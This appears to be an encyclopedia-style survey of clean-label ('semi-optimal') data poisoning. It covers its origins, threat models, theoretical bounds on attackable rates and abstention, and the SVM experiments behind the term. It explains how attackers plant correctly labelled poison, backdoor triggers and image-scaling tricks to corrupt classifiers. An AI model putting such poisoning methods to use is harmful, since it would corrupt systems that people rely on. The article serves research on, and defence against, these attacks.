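# Semi-Optimal (Clean-Label) Data Poisoning: When an Attacker Who Can Change Only the Features Is a Realistic Threat

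## Poisoning training data without touching the labels

In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In a semi-optimal attack, the attacker changes only the inputs of some training examples, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of an email, and leaves the labels that identify each input unchanged. Fereshteh Razmi and Li Xiong of Emory University introduced the term in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021). Most researchers call nearly the same attack clean-label poisoning.

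These attacks attract interest because, in many systems, the person who supplies an input has no say in its label. Anyone can email a company, for example, but the recipients decide whether to mark the message as spam. It is less clear whether this makes the attack a realistic danger, because an attacker who cannot set labels may also lack other things the attack needs, or may have a simpler way to do the same harm.

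### The attacker's problem

Most of the research concerns supervised learning, in which a developer trains a model on examples that each pair an input x with a label y. For a spam filter, x might be a list of numbers recording which words a message contains, and y is "spam" or "legitimate". Those numbers are the input features. The model has adjustable parameters, written θ, and a loss function ℓ measures how far its prediction falls from the label. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n examples:

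$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

This formula treats honest and planted examples the same way. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) pointed out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that an attacker usually cannot get into an existing training database but may well be able to supply new data. For instance, developers train malware detectors on samples from web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks).

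Choosing the planted examples well is a problem with two levels. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research, give a general form, which in slightly simpler notation reads:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L\big(V, \theta^*(\delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} L\big(D \cup D_p^{\delta}, \theta\big)$$

Here L is a model's loss on a whole set of examples, and D is the clean training data. The attacker adds D_p, a set of pairs (x + δ, y′), where δ is the change to an input and y′ is the label that goes into training with it. Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make. The right-hand problem is the victim's ordinary training run with the poison included. In the left-hand problem, the attacker picks the changes that make the resulting model do as badly as possible on V, a set of clean examples for measuring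 the damage. To judge a candidate poison, the attacker must work out what model the victim would end up with, which takes a lot of computation for large neural networks.

A toy spam filter shows what happens when the attacker cannot control the label y′. Suppose the filter scores each message from 0 to 20 for suspicious wording, and training puts the cut-off halfway between the average legitimate score and the average spam score. Three legitimate messages score 1, 2 and 3, and three spam messages score 7, 8 and 9, so the cut-off is 5. An attacker who wants more spam to get through adds one copy of the spam message that scored 8 to the training data.

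| Attack | Label of the added message | Score of the added message | New cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | changed to legitimate | 8, unaltered | 5.75 |
| Optimal attack | changed to legitimate | raised to 20 | 7.25 |
| Semi-optimal attack | still spam | raised to 20 | 6.5 |
| Semi-optimal attack, change of at most 4 points | still spam | raised to 12 | 5.5 |

The optimal attack does the most damage, since the existing spam message with a score of 7 now passes. The semi-optimal attack cannot manage that. But a new message scoring 6, which the untouched filter would have stopped, gets through, and every label in the training set is correct. (That the semi-optimal attack beats label flipping here is an accident of the numbers.)

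Label flipping is the case of the general problem in which δ is zero and the attacker chooses which labels to change. Finding the best set of flips is NP-hard and impractical for large datasets, so attackers use rules of thumb. The optimal attack, in Razmi and Xiong's usage, changes both the inputs and the labels. A label can't be adjusted gradually, so the attacker flips it first and then adjusts the input step by step in whatever direction most increases the loss. A semi-optimal attack keeps the labels fixed (y′ = y), so the attacker can change only δ.

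Clean-label poisoning usually also requires a perturbation limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, on how far each input may move. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) includes such a limit in its threat model, with changes too small for a person to notice. Razmi and Xiong's definition of semi-optimal poisoning has no limit, and in their experiments the semi-optimal poisons altered their inputs more drastically than the optimal ones did. The two terms therefore overlap but are not synonyms, since a semi-optimal poison may be unrecognizable and still carry its original label.

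### Where the idea came from

This concern predates both names. In 2006 Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, studied programs that learn to recognise internet worms from captured traffic. They described a "delusive" adversary, whose samples are all correctly labelled but contain misleading features. A worm's author could add irrelevant strings of bytes to early copies, wait for the program to learn to identify the worm by those strings, and then leave them out of later copies.

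Biggio and colleagues came to the problem through a weakness in their own attack on the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. The attack copies an example from one class, gives it the other class's label and then optimises the input. In closing, they called this control over labels "an important practical limitation". A spam filter takes its labels from its users, so an attacker can send any message but can't know what label it will get. They wrote that poison for such a system would have to satisfy "certain side constraints to fool the labeling oracle", where the oracle is whoever or whatever assigns the labels.

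An attacker can get around the limitation by fooling the labeller, or by designing poison that does harm under the label an honest labeller gives it. Research on images mostly took the second approach. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) lists several early names for the restriction, including "defensible", "plausible" and "visually indistinguishable". The name that stuck, "clean-label", came from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which proposed training examples "cleanly labeled by a certified authority" instead of by the attacker. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) contrasts this with the 2012 attack, since clean-label poison has to stay harmful even after an expert has labelled it correctly.

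Razmi and Xiong were building a detector for several kinds of poisoning. Besides label flipping and the optimal attack, they included an attack that keeps the original labels and optimises only the inputs. They justify it in a single sentence, writing that the attack "can be realistic when the attacker has no control over the labeling process".

Taking away control of the labels makes a threat model more realistic in that respect only, because the attacker may still need other powers. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the victim's training data, and conceded that this was generally unrealistic. The attacker in Shafahi and colleagues' paper does not know the training data but does know the model and its parameters. *Megatron* (2024), on backdoors in image models, assumes an attacker who only provides data and does not know the model's architecture, the training method or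 any defences.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls clean-label poisoning a realistic threat model for cases where labelling happens outside the training process, as when antivirus products label malware. NIST also notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors where the attacker can also choose the labels.

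### What it means for a label to stay correct

When researchers call a poisoned example's label correct, they may mean that the attacker did not edit it, that an independent labeller would assign it to the altered input, or that it is true. Usually all three hold, but when only some do, whether an attack works depends on which ones.

Tsipras and colleagues altered images by increasing amounts while keeping the original labels. The images still matched their labels after small changes, but large changes made the labels visibly wrong. Tsipras and colleagues therefore ask for what they call label-consistency, meaning that every poisoned example appears correctly labelled to a human. A visibly altered image can still meet this condition. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) shows a handwritten 0 covered in obvious noise after 12,000 rounds of poisoning,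 and a person still reads it as a 0.

An honest labeller can also mislabel an image if the model receives a different version of it. Image software commonly shrinks pictures to a fixed size before they reach the model. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) describes how an attacker can arrange the pixels so that the full-size picture shows sheep and the shrunken one shows a wolf. A careful labeller who looks at the full-size picture writes "sheep", and the model then trains on a wolf with that label. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used image scaling in the same way to hide clean-label poison from anyone inspecting the full-size images.

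A labeller can also assign a label that differs from the true one. Newsome and colleagues consider a crude rule that treats traffic as suspicious only if it comes from an address already seen scanning for open ports. A worm that carries a ready-made list of victims doesn't need to scan, so the rule labels its traffic innocuous. An attacker who knows the rule can therefore get a false label into the training data without editing anything.

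A flipped label can become more accurate as an attack proceeds. In one of Biggio and colleagues' examples, the attacker copies a handwritten 7 and labels it 1, and the optimisation then straightens the lower stroke of the 7 until it starts to resemble a 1.

The literature uses "clean-label" inconsistently. Qiu's comparison of attacks classifies the 2012 attack as clean-label, although the attack starts by flipping a label, while Cinà and colleagues put it among the attacks that change both inputs and labels. Qiu also proposes a stricter notion of a "clean sample", which treats the attacker's lack of control over labelling and the agreement of human labellers as separate conditions. This separation is what makes the notion useful for judging real systems.

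### Input features and learned features

The term "feature space" is also ambiguous. Razmi and Xiong use it for the input features, such as pixel values. Shafahi and colleagues use it for learned features, which are the values a neural network computes in its next-to-last layer. An attacker can edit an image's pixels directly but can control its learned features only by searching for pixels that produce them.

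The distinction matters because a small change in the pixels can make a large change in the learned features. Clean-label attacks on neural networks exploit this. In feature collision, for example, a poisoned image looks like one class to a person, but its learned features resemble those of another class. In the 2012 paper, "feature space" instead means the space into which a support vector machine's kernel, a mathematical measure of similarity, implicitly maps the inputs. Biggio and colleagues optimised the inputs themselves because an attacker has no practical access to that space.

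Sometimes an attacker can't directly set even the input features. The features of a handwritten digit are its pixels, so the attacker can change them with a drawing program. But software extracts and rescales the features of an email, and the feature values that would make the best poison may not match any message a person could write. Biggio and colleagues left this as an open problem.

### What the attacker is after

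The outer half of the two-level problem depends on the attacker's goal. Cinà and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs. An indiscriminate attack shifts the boundary between the classes so that the classifier misclassifies stop signs in general as speed-limit signs. A targeted attack makes it misclassify one particular stop sign while still classifying nearly all the others correctly. A backdoor attack makes it misclassify any stop sign that carries a trigger, a pattern known to the attacker.

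The earlier formula describes the indiscriminate case, in which the attacker maximises the loss on ordinary examples. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises that loss to avoid notice, and also minimises the loss on the target input paired with the attacker's chosen label. A backdoor attack replaces the single target with inputs bearing the trigger. Its usual measure of success is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class once the trigger is added.

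The attacker needs different things for each of these goals. A backdoor requires access twice, during training to plant the association and later to put the trigger on an input. Razmi and Xiong left backdoors out of their paper and measured their attacks by the loss of accuracy, so the original semi-optimal attack was indiscriminate. Much of the clean-label work on images is about single targets or backdoors, so its results do not automatically apply to indiscriminate attacks.

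### What decides whether the threat is realistic

How realistic the attack is depends heavily on the poison fraction, the share of training examples the attacker supplies or alters. A stranger can leave pictures on the web for a data-collecting program to find, while an insider may be able to alter much more of the data. Cinà and colleagues observe that indiscriminate clean-label attacks on neural networks assume the attacker controls a large fraction of the training set, and they doubt that attackers could often get that much control when the data comes from many people.

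The labels may come from a hired annotator, the product's users, or another program. They may also come from the uploader, whose own tag or caption becomes the label. In that case the attacker controls the labels, and the premise of the semi-optimal attack fails.

The attacker's task also depends on whether the victim keeps existing labels. An attacker who alters images in an already labelled collection only needs nobody to review them again, because the old labels stay attached however odd the images become. Razmi and Xiong's definition fits this case closely. An attacker who supplies new inputs has to expect a labeller to judge them, so the labeller must also give the poisoned inputs the label that the attack depends on. The same applies to altered images if the developer relabels the collection before training.

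Finally, the attacker may have an easier route. Shafahi and colleagues note that an attacker who controls even one label can carry out a targeted attack without optimisation, by adding the target itself with the wrong label and letting the model memorise it. NIST gives this as the reason researchers mostly study targeted poisoning in the clean-label setting. An attacker who can alter what the finished model sees may not need poison either, since disguising that one input could be enough. In an example from Shafahi and colleagues, a retailer wants an organisation's spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but it can send its own to people in the organisation whose mail the filter learns from.

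## What theory proves about correctly labelled poison

Suppose every email the retailer sends gets the label an accurate reader would give it. Learning theorists have studied an idealized version of this case, in which the attacker can add any inputs to the training data but a fixed true rule determines every label. They have proved that if the training method fits all of its data, such poison can hardly lower the model's overall accuracy. It can still cause mistakes on inputs the attacker chooses.

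### Why overall accuracy barely falls

The theorems concern a learner (a training algorithm) that picks its model from a fixed class of rules. Most theorems assume the realizable case, where one rule in the class, written h*, labels every input correctly. A consistent learner always outputs a rule from the class that fits all its training examples.

In the toy spam filter from the previous section, the rules are the possible cut-offs. The legitimate training messages scored at most 3 and the spam at least 7, so any cut-off between 3 and 7 fits. Adding correctly labelled messages can narrow that range but can't widen it, so a consistent learner will still choose a cut-off between 3 and 7 whatever the attacker sends.

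In general, a rule that fits the clean examples and the poison together also fits the clean examples alone. With enough random clean examples, every rule that fits them very probably has a low error, so poison that moves the learner from one such rule to another does little overall harm. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, show that the expected error is at most O(d log(m/d)/m) for m clean examples and any number of correctly labelled additions, where O(·) leaves out constant factors. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, which is 1 for cut-offs and 2 for intervals on a line.

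This theorem does not rule out Razmi and Xiong's attack, which aimed to lower overall accuracy. It applies only to consistent learners, which many ordinary training methods are not. For example, the toy filter averages scores, so adding two spam messages that score 20 moves its cut-off to 7.4, and it then passes a spam message from its own training data. The theorem also covers only added examples, whereas Razmi and Xiong's attacker alters existing ones, which removes clean examples.

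Larsen and colleagues found that some more refined learners do worse than plain consistent ones. When trained on m clean examples, the one-inclusion graph algorithm has a better guarantee than consistent learners, with expected error of order d/m. But this guarantee requires the test input to be statistically interchangeable with the training inputs. An attacker who sees the clean examples and then adds m correctly labelled ones can violate that requirement and raise the error to 1/4, even when d is 1 and the attacker doesn't know the test input. If the attacker must choose the additions before seeing the clean examples, the d/m guarantee still holds.

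### The attackable rate

A low overall error is little comfort to someone whose own input the attacker has singled out. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, measure this danger with the clean-label attackable rate. Their attacker knows the true rule h*, the clean training set S and the test input x, and adds a set of correctly labelled examples P(h*, S, x) designed for that input. The attackable rate of a learner A is the share of test inputs on which the best such attacker succeeds:

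$$\operatorname{atk}(h^*, S, A) = \sup_{P}\; \Pr_{x}\Big[A\big(S \cup P(h^*, S, x)\big)(x) \neq h^*(x)\Big]$$

The error rate under attack can't be lower than the ordinary error rate, because the attacker can choose to add nothing, and it can be much higher, because the attacker may use different poison for each test point x.

Blum and colleagues illustrate the difference with intervals on the line from 0 to 1. Each rule calls one interval positive and everything else negative. Suppose every point on the line is truly negative and the training points lie at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. One consistent learner calls the longest empty gap positive. The gaps, including those at the ends of the line, have lengths 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, so the learner picks one of the two longer gaps and correctly calls the input 0.6 negative.

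An attacker who wants the learner to misclassify 0.6 adds correctly labelled negative examples at 0.1, 0.35 and 0.85. These split every gap except the one from 0.5 to 0.7. That gap is now the longest, so the learner labels 0.6 positive. If test inputs are spread evenly along the line, the learner's overall error falls from 30% to 20%. But the attacker could cause a mistake at any input outside the training set in the same way, so the attackable rate is 100%.

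A second learner labels as positive only the smallest interval containing all the positive examples, or nothing if there are none. In this example it never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the true label is positive between 0.4 and 0.8, so the points at 0.5 and 0.7 are positive. The learner picks the interval from 0.5 to 0.7 and wrongly labels the rest of the true interval negative. Any correctly labelled positive the attacker adds can only widen the learner's interval towards the true one, and correctly labelled negatives fall outside it. Poison therefore creates no new mistakes, so the attackable rate equals the ordinary error, which shrinks roughly as 1/m.

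Both learners are consistent and choose from the same rules, differing only in which of the fitting rules they prefer. Poison can work against a consistent learner only on inputs where the fitting rules disagree. For cut-offs that region is small, so any consistent learner is safe. Blum and colleagues show that the second learner's cautious strategy also works for every class of finite VC dimension in which the overlap of two positive regions is itself a permitted positive region.

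### How much clean data protection takes

Some types of classifier cannot be learned safely by any learner. Linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line, a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions, are one example. Blum and colleagues prove that they are not robustly learnable in two or more dimensions. If the target attackable rate and the permitted chance of failure are both small enough, no finite number of clean examples is enough to meet them.

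In the three-dimensional version of the proof, all inputs lie on the surface of a ball. The true boundary is a plane that cuts this surface in a circle, and every clean example is a positive point on that circle. To attack an input x on the circle, the attacker adds points other than x from a mirror-image circle that touches the first only at x. These added points are all truly negative. The learner sees two circles with opposite labels and cannot tell which one marks the true boundary. The input x is positive if the first circle does and negative if the second does, so any learner gets x wrong half the time.

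That construction puts the clean data exactly on the boundary, whereas real classes may have a gap between them, called a margin. With a margin, linear classifiers become robustly learnable, but the data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions k. For inputs scaled to about unit length, a margin of 1/8 and k above 256, Blum and colleagues prove that any learner can have an expected attackable rate above r as long as

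$$m \le \frac{e^{(k-1)/128}}{192\,r}$$

For a rate of 1%, the right-hand side is about 1,300 examples when k is 1,000 and nearly 14 billion when k is 3,072, the number of values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The bound applies to a data distribution built for the proof, so it doesn't mean that real photographs need this much data. For the support vector machine, a similar bound holds even if the attacker adds only one example.

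A limit on the number of poisons helps the defender much more. If the attacker can add at most t examples, the learner can divide the training data at random into 10t + 1 blocks, train a model on each and take a majority vote, an idea that some certified defences also use. With t = 2 there are 21 blocks. A wrong verdict takes 11 votes, and the two poisons can spoil at most two blocks, so at least nine models trained on purely clean data must also be wrong. Ignoring logarithms, the number of examples this method needs is

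$$M_t(r) = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d\,t}{r}\right)$$

which grows almost linearly with t. Blum and colleagues also construct classes for which no learner can do much better. Leaving out constants and logarithms, 100 poisons against a million clean examples would put about 1% of inputs at risk when d is 100.

The voting method works equally well against poisons with false labels, and it needs no more data. So in the worst case, an attacker with a fixed number of poisons is about as dangerous with correct labels as with false ones. Blum and colleagues add that restricting the attacker to correct labels may still matter for particular classes or learners.

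### Replacing examples instead of adding them

An attacker may also be able to replace clean examples. In a p-tampering attack, the attacker gains control of each training example independently with probability p and may swap it for any other correctly labelled example. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, call such attacks "defensible" because the attacker can always claim that the examples came from the ordinary source.

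Suppose a deterministic learner gets a chosen input wrong with probability μ over the random draw of its training data. The attack raises that probability to about μ/(1 − p + pμ). If μ and p are both 10%, the probability of error rises from 10% to only about 11%.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also show that p-tampering can't prevent learning overall in the realizable case, for any p below 1. If false labels were allowed, an attacker who controlled about half the data could make two-class labels useless by assigning them at random. Learning can fail even with true labels if the attacker sees the examples first and then chooses which ones to replace, up to the same fraction p, because the attacker can remove the examples that distinguish two candidate rules.

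Choosing which examples to replace also makes targeted attacks much stronger. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody prove that, for any learner without randomness, an attacker can raise the error on a chosen input from μ to at least 1 − τ by replacing no more than

$$\sqrt{m \,\ln\frac{1}{\mu\tau}}$$

examples with other correctly labelled ones. Say the learner gets the input wrong for 1% of the training sets it might have drawn, and the attacker wants to succeed 99% of the time. With 10,000 training examples, about 304 replacements are enough, or 3% of the data. With a million examples the attacker needs about 3,035, or 0.3%.

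The proof uses concentration of measure. The learner gets the chosen input wrong on a fraction μ of the training sets of size m that it might have drawn. When m is large, almost every possible training set differs from one of these bad sets in only about √m places. The attacker finds a nearby bad set and swaps in the examples that differ. Since honest sampling could have produced the bad set, none of its examples needs to look strange.

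This first proof showed only that suitable replacements exist, and its attacker must see the whole training set before acting. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) removed both limitations for inputs whose starting error doesn't shrink as the data grows. Its attack runs in polynomial time and makes each replacement without knowing the later examples. The attacker must still be able to run the learner, look up true labels and sample from the source of the data. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends efficient attacks of this kind to much smaller starting errors.

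These results show how much an attacker can increase the error on one given input, but not how many inputs are vulnerable. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) answers that question for an attacker who knows the test input and replaces a fraction η of the training examples with any others, including falsely labelled ones. In the realizable case, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is Θ(dη), which means it is within constant factors of dη. If the attacker replaces √m of the m examples, then η = 1/√m, and the guaranteed error is of order d/√m, which still goes to zero as m grows.

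The two findings are compatible because an attacker can easily cause errors on inputs that the learner already sometimes gets wrong, but a well-designed learner has few such inputs. However, the bound is useful only for simple classes. With 3% of the data replaced, dη reaches 1 when d is about 33, and beyond that the bound guarantees nothing.

### Letting the learner abstain

In all of these results, the learner must answer on every input. Blum and colleagues left open whether letting the learner say "I don't know" would help. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) studied that option in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, for inputs that arrive one at a time. They give medical diagnosis as an example of a task where giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

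In each of T rounds, the learner receives an input that is either an honest random draw or injected by the attacker, and it isn't told which. It predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the true label. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, and so does abstaining on an honest input, but abstaining on an injected input does not. If the learner couldn't abstain, an attacker could force repeated errors even when the learner only has to find a simple cut-off, by sending inputs from the range where the cut-off is still uncertain.

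If the learner knows the distribution of honest inputs, Goel and colleagues showed that it can keep its total error to O(d² log T), however many inputs the attacker injects. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved this to O(d log T). Their learner keeps track of V, the set of rules it has not yet ruled out, and measures how much uncertainty remains in it:

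$$\Theta_\beta(V) = \sum_{j=0}^{d} \beta^{\,j}\, \rho_j(V)$$

Here ρ_j(V) is the probability that the rules in V can label j fresh honest inputs in every possible way, and β is a number the designer chooses. When an input arrives, the learner computes what Θ would be under each of the two labels. If both values exceed three-quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value.

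A wrong prediction leaves the learner with the smaller value, so each mistake cuts Θ by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, the learner makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. Both values are rarely large for an honest input, and the expected number of needless abstentions is at most 2T/β. For intervals on a line, with a million rounds and β set to a million, the learner makes at most 96 mistakes and is expected to abstain needlessly at most twice.

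A learner that doesn't know the honest distribution does much worse. Goel and colleagues gave an algorithm for classes of VC dimension 1 whose error is O(√(T log T)), and Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that for some of these classes, any learner has an error of order √T. Their construction divides the rounds into about √T blocks, each with its own source of inputs. One block, chosen at random, is honest, and the learner can't tell which. Within each block, about one input in √T is positive, and the learner can't recognise it until it has appeared. If the learner predicts, it is wrong with probability about 1/√T, and if it abstains, it is penalised with about the same probability, which is the chance that the block is the honest one. Either way, the total error over T rounds is about √T.

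Blanchard and colleagues proved that if the attacker fixes the injections in advance, then for every class of finite VC dimension d and any α in [0, 1), a learner can hold its mistakes to O(T^α) and its expected needless abstentions to O(dT^(1−α)). Balancing the two gives a total of O(√(dT)), and for some classes no learner can improve on that order. They also proved similar bounds against attackers who adapt to the learner's behaviour, but only for some classes, including linear classifiers, and these bounds depend more heavily on the number of dimensions.

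Edelman and Goel also found a learner for straight-line classifiers in the plane whose total error over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), although Blum and colleagues had shown that the same class is not robustly learnable. Abstention partly explains the difference, but the two results also measure harm differently. Under the attackable rate, the attacker can use any number of injections against a single victim. In the sequential setting, that victim is only one of the T rounds, so an error there adds little to the total. A good bound on total error therefore doesn't protect any particular person's input.

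### How far the assumptions hold

The theorems about correct labels mostly assume that the truth contains no noise. Blum and colleagues kept to the realizable case because it is unclear how best to define a clean label outside it. If careful readers disagree about a borderline email, an attacker may be able to get either label without anyone making an obvious mistake.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) analyses how noise affects learning when an attacker knows the test example and its label, and can change a fraction η of the training examples in any way, including their labels. Noise raises the lowest achievable excess error, measured relative to the best rule in the class, from order dη to order √(dη), ignoring logarithms. If η is 1% and d is 1, that is an increase from 1% to 10%, leaving out constants.

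In the simplest case, a learner predicts a coin toss from past tosses. It should almost always predict heads when the chance of heads is 1/2 + √η, and tails when it is 1/2 − √η. Somewhere between these points, changing the share of heads by about η must change the probability that the learner predicts heads by about √η. An attacker who can alter that share of the tosses can exploit this change.

To reach the √(dη) rate, the learner has to choose its rule partly at random, favouring rules with fewer training errors. Hanneke and colleagues had shown that an attacker can force any learner without randomness to at least twice the error of the best rule. If the labels are nearly coin tosses, the learner's error is then close to 100%. Much less is known about noise when the attacker is restricted to correct labels. A thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and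 Noisy Settings* (2025), gives a robust learner for cut-offs with randomly flipped labels, assuming the learner can abstain and knows the distribution of inputs.

Some systems get noiseless labels, which human judgements of spam or photographs can't guarantee. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and starts work before the program has computed the answer. That computation soon gives the correct label, and someone who supplies the program's inputs cannot falsify it.

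The assumption that the attacker knows the true rule, the clean data and the target is stronger. A retailer trying to block a competitor's emails may have a fair idea of the target but is unlikely to have the company's mail archive. Lacking the clean data can matter a great deal, since the one-inclusion graph algorithm keeps its good guarantee when the attacker can't see that data.

The attackable rate also puts no limit on the number of poisons. Blum and colleagues note that the attackers in their impossibility proofs never add more examples than the original training set contains, but poison can still make up half of the final set. An outsider who supplies a tiny share of the data is closer to the case with at most t poisons, where the danger is proportional to dt/m.

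Finally, the theory assumes that the labeller applies the true rule correctly to every input, however odd. In the proof for linear classifiers, some of the poison lies very close to the target, just across the true boundary. Human labellers are least reliable there, and if one gives such a point the target's true label, the attack fails.

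## Experiments on support vector machines, where the term began

Razmi and Xiong tried their semi-optimal attack on support vector machines, which Biggio and colleagues had attacked in 2012. Razmi and Xiong chose them because poisoning lowers their accuracy more easily than that of complicated models such as neural networks. Support vector machines are also simple enough to show why an attacker who keeps the original labels often does little damage, and how the attacker must change a training example to do more.

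### Which training points shape the boundary

A linear support vector machine gives each input x a score, f(x) = w·x + b, and assigns x to one class if the score is positive and to the other if it is negative. Training finds the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest possible empty band around it. The edges of the band lie where the score is +1 or −1, and the margin is the distance from the boundary to either edge. A hard-margin machine allows no training points inside the band or on the wrong side of the boundary. A soft-margin machine allows some, with a penalty that depends on a constant C.

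The trained score is a weighted sum over the training points:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, y_i \,(x_i \cdot x) + b$$

Here y_i is the label, +1 or −1, and α_i is the weight of training point i. A point inside the band or on the wrong side has the full weight C, and a point on the edge has a weight between 0 and C. A correctly classified point beyond the band has a weight of zero, and Biggio and colleagues call it a reserve point. Removing a reserve point, or adding another, leaves the boundary exactly where it was. (For curved boundaries, a kernel takes the place of the product x_i · x.)

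Suppose each input is a single number and the correct label is positive for every number above 0. The training set has negatives at −3, −2 and −1 and positives at 1, 2 and 3. A hard-margin machine puts its boundary at 0, halfway between the closest opposing points, −1 and 1. Those two points each have a weight of 0.5, and the other four have a weight of 0. An attacker now adds one point labelled positive. The last column of the table is calculated for test inputs spread evenly from −3 to 3.

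| Position of the added positive | Is the label true? | New boundary | Test inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | yes | 0 | none |
| 0.2 | yes | −0.4 | 6.7% |
| barely above 0 | yes | almost −0.5 | almost 8.3% |
| −0.9 | no | −0.95 | 15.8% |

The point at 2.5 is a reserve point, so it changes nothing. The point at 0.2 becomes the nearest positive, and the boundary moves to −0.4, halfway between it and −1. A correctly labeled positive must lie above 0, so no number of such points can push the boundary past −0.5. This is an example of the general limit on how much correctly labeled points can affect a learner that fits all its data. The mislabeled positive at −0.9 moves the boundary almost twice as far as any correctly labeled one could.

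### The 2012 attack

Biggio and colleagues' attacker has the training data and a separate validation set for measuring the damage. The attacker creates the poison by copying a point and flipping its label. The attacker then retrains the machine with the poison included, works out which small movement of the poison would most increase the loss on the validation set, and moves it a short way in that direction. These last three steps repeat until the loss stops rising noticeably.

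The loss here is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). It is zero for an input that scores beyond the correct edge of the band, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The steps have to be tiny because the formula for the best direction holds only while no training point changes group, for instance from reserve point to edge point. With a linear boundary, the loss can keep rising as the poison point moves away, so Biggio and colleagues also limited its distance from the rest of the data.

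They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using the pairs 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each training set had 100 images and each validation set 500. In the runs they illustrate, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The flipped label caused only part of this increase. The error after the first step is what a random label flip alone would have caused, and optimising the pixels raised it well beyond that.

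Adding more poisoned images raised the error further, though the results varied a lot from run to run, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to the small samples. The small training set also makes the attack look stronger, because one image in a hundred is 1% of the data. In a collection of a million images, the same share would take 10,000 poisoned images.

### Why most correctly labelled points get stuck

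The 2012 formula for the best direction shows what goes wrong when the attacker doesn't flip the label first. In condensed notation, it is

$$\nabla_{x_c} L = \alpha_c \sum_{k} \left( A_k + B_k \right)$$

where x_c is the poison, L is the validation loss and the sum runs over the validation points that currently incur a loss. A_k is the direct effect of moving the poison on the loss at validation point k. B_k is the indirect effect, which arises because the points on the edge of the band change their weights, and b shifts, to keep the solution optimal. Both are multiplied by α_c, the poison's own weight.

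A flipped copy taken from deep inside the other class starts on the wrong side of the boundary with the full weight C, so the attacker has a gradient to follow from the first step. A copy that keeps its true label usually starts as a reserve point. Its weight is zero, which makes the whole expression zero and leaves the attacker no gradient to follow. In the example above, moving the positive point from 2.5 to 2.4 or 2.6 does not change the loss, which stays constant until the point gets down to 1.

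Biggio and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with flipped labels. They warn that a poison that starts too close to its new class may become a reserve point, "which halts further progress". In the attack's published code, *CAttackPoisoningSVM*, Biggio and Demontis handle this case by returning a gradient of all zeros whenever the poison's weight is zero. The code is part of SecML, a library for testing the security of machine learning. Razmi and Xiong generated their optimal attacks with a modified version of that library, and the same program has an option named "opt-notlabel", which appears to be the semi-optimal attack.

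Razmi and Xiong report that most semi-optimal points "get stuck in local maxima", hardly change and do little harm. They don't explain why, so the zero-weight explanation is an inference from the 2012 formula. If that explanation is right, "local maxima" is slightly misleading, because the stuck points are on a plateau and a large enough jump could get them off it.

Some classifiers have no such plateau. A method that fits its scores to the targets +1 and −1 by least squares penalises a positive example that scores 5 as heavily as one that scores −3, since both miss the target by 4. Correctly labelled points far from the boundary therefore still affect its position. On the six points above, an ordinary least-squares fit also puts the boundary at 0. Adding a correctly labelled positive at 20 would not move the support vector machine's boundary, but it shifts the least-squares boundary to about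 1.04, so the fit misclassifies the original training point at 1.

In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked three methods that use squared loss. The task was to detect malicious PDF files from counts of 114 keywords. The researchers capped each count at 20 because an attacker could otherwise add keywords without limit and influence the training arbitrarily.

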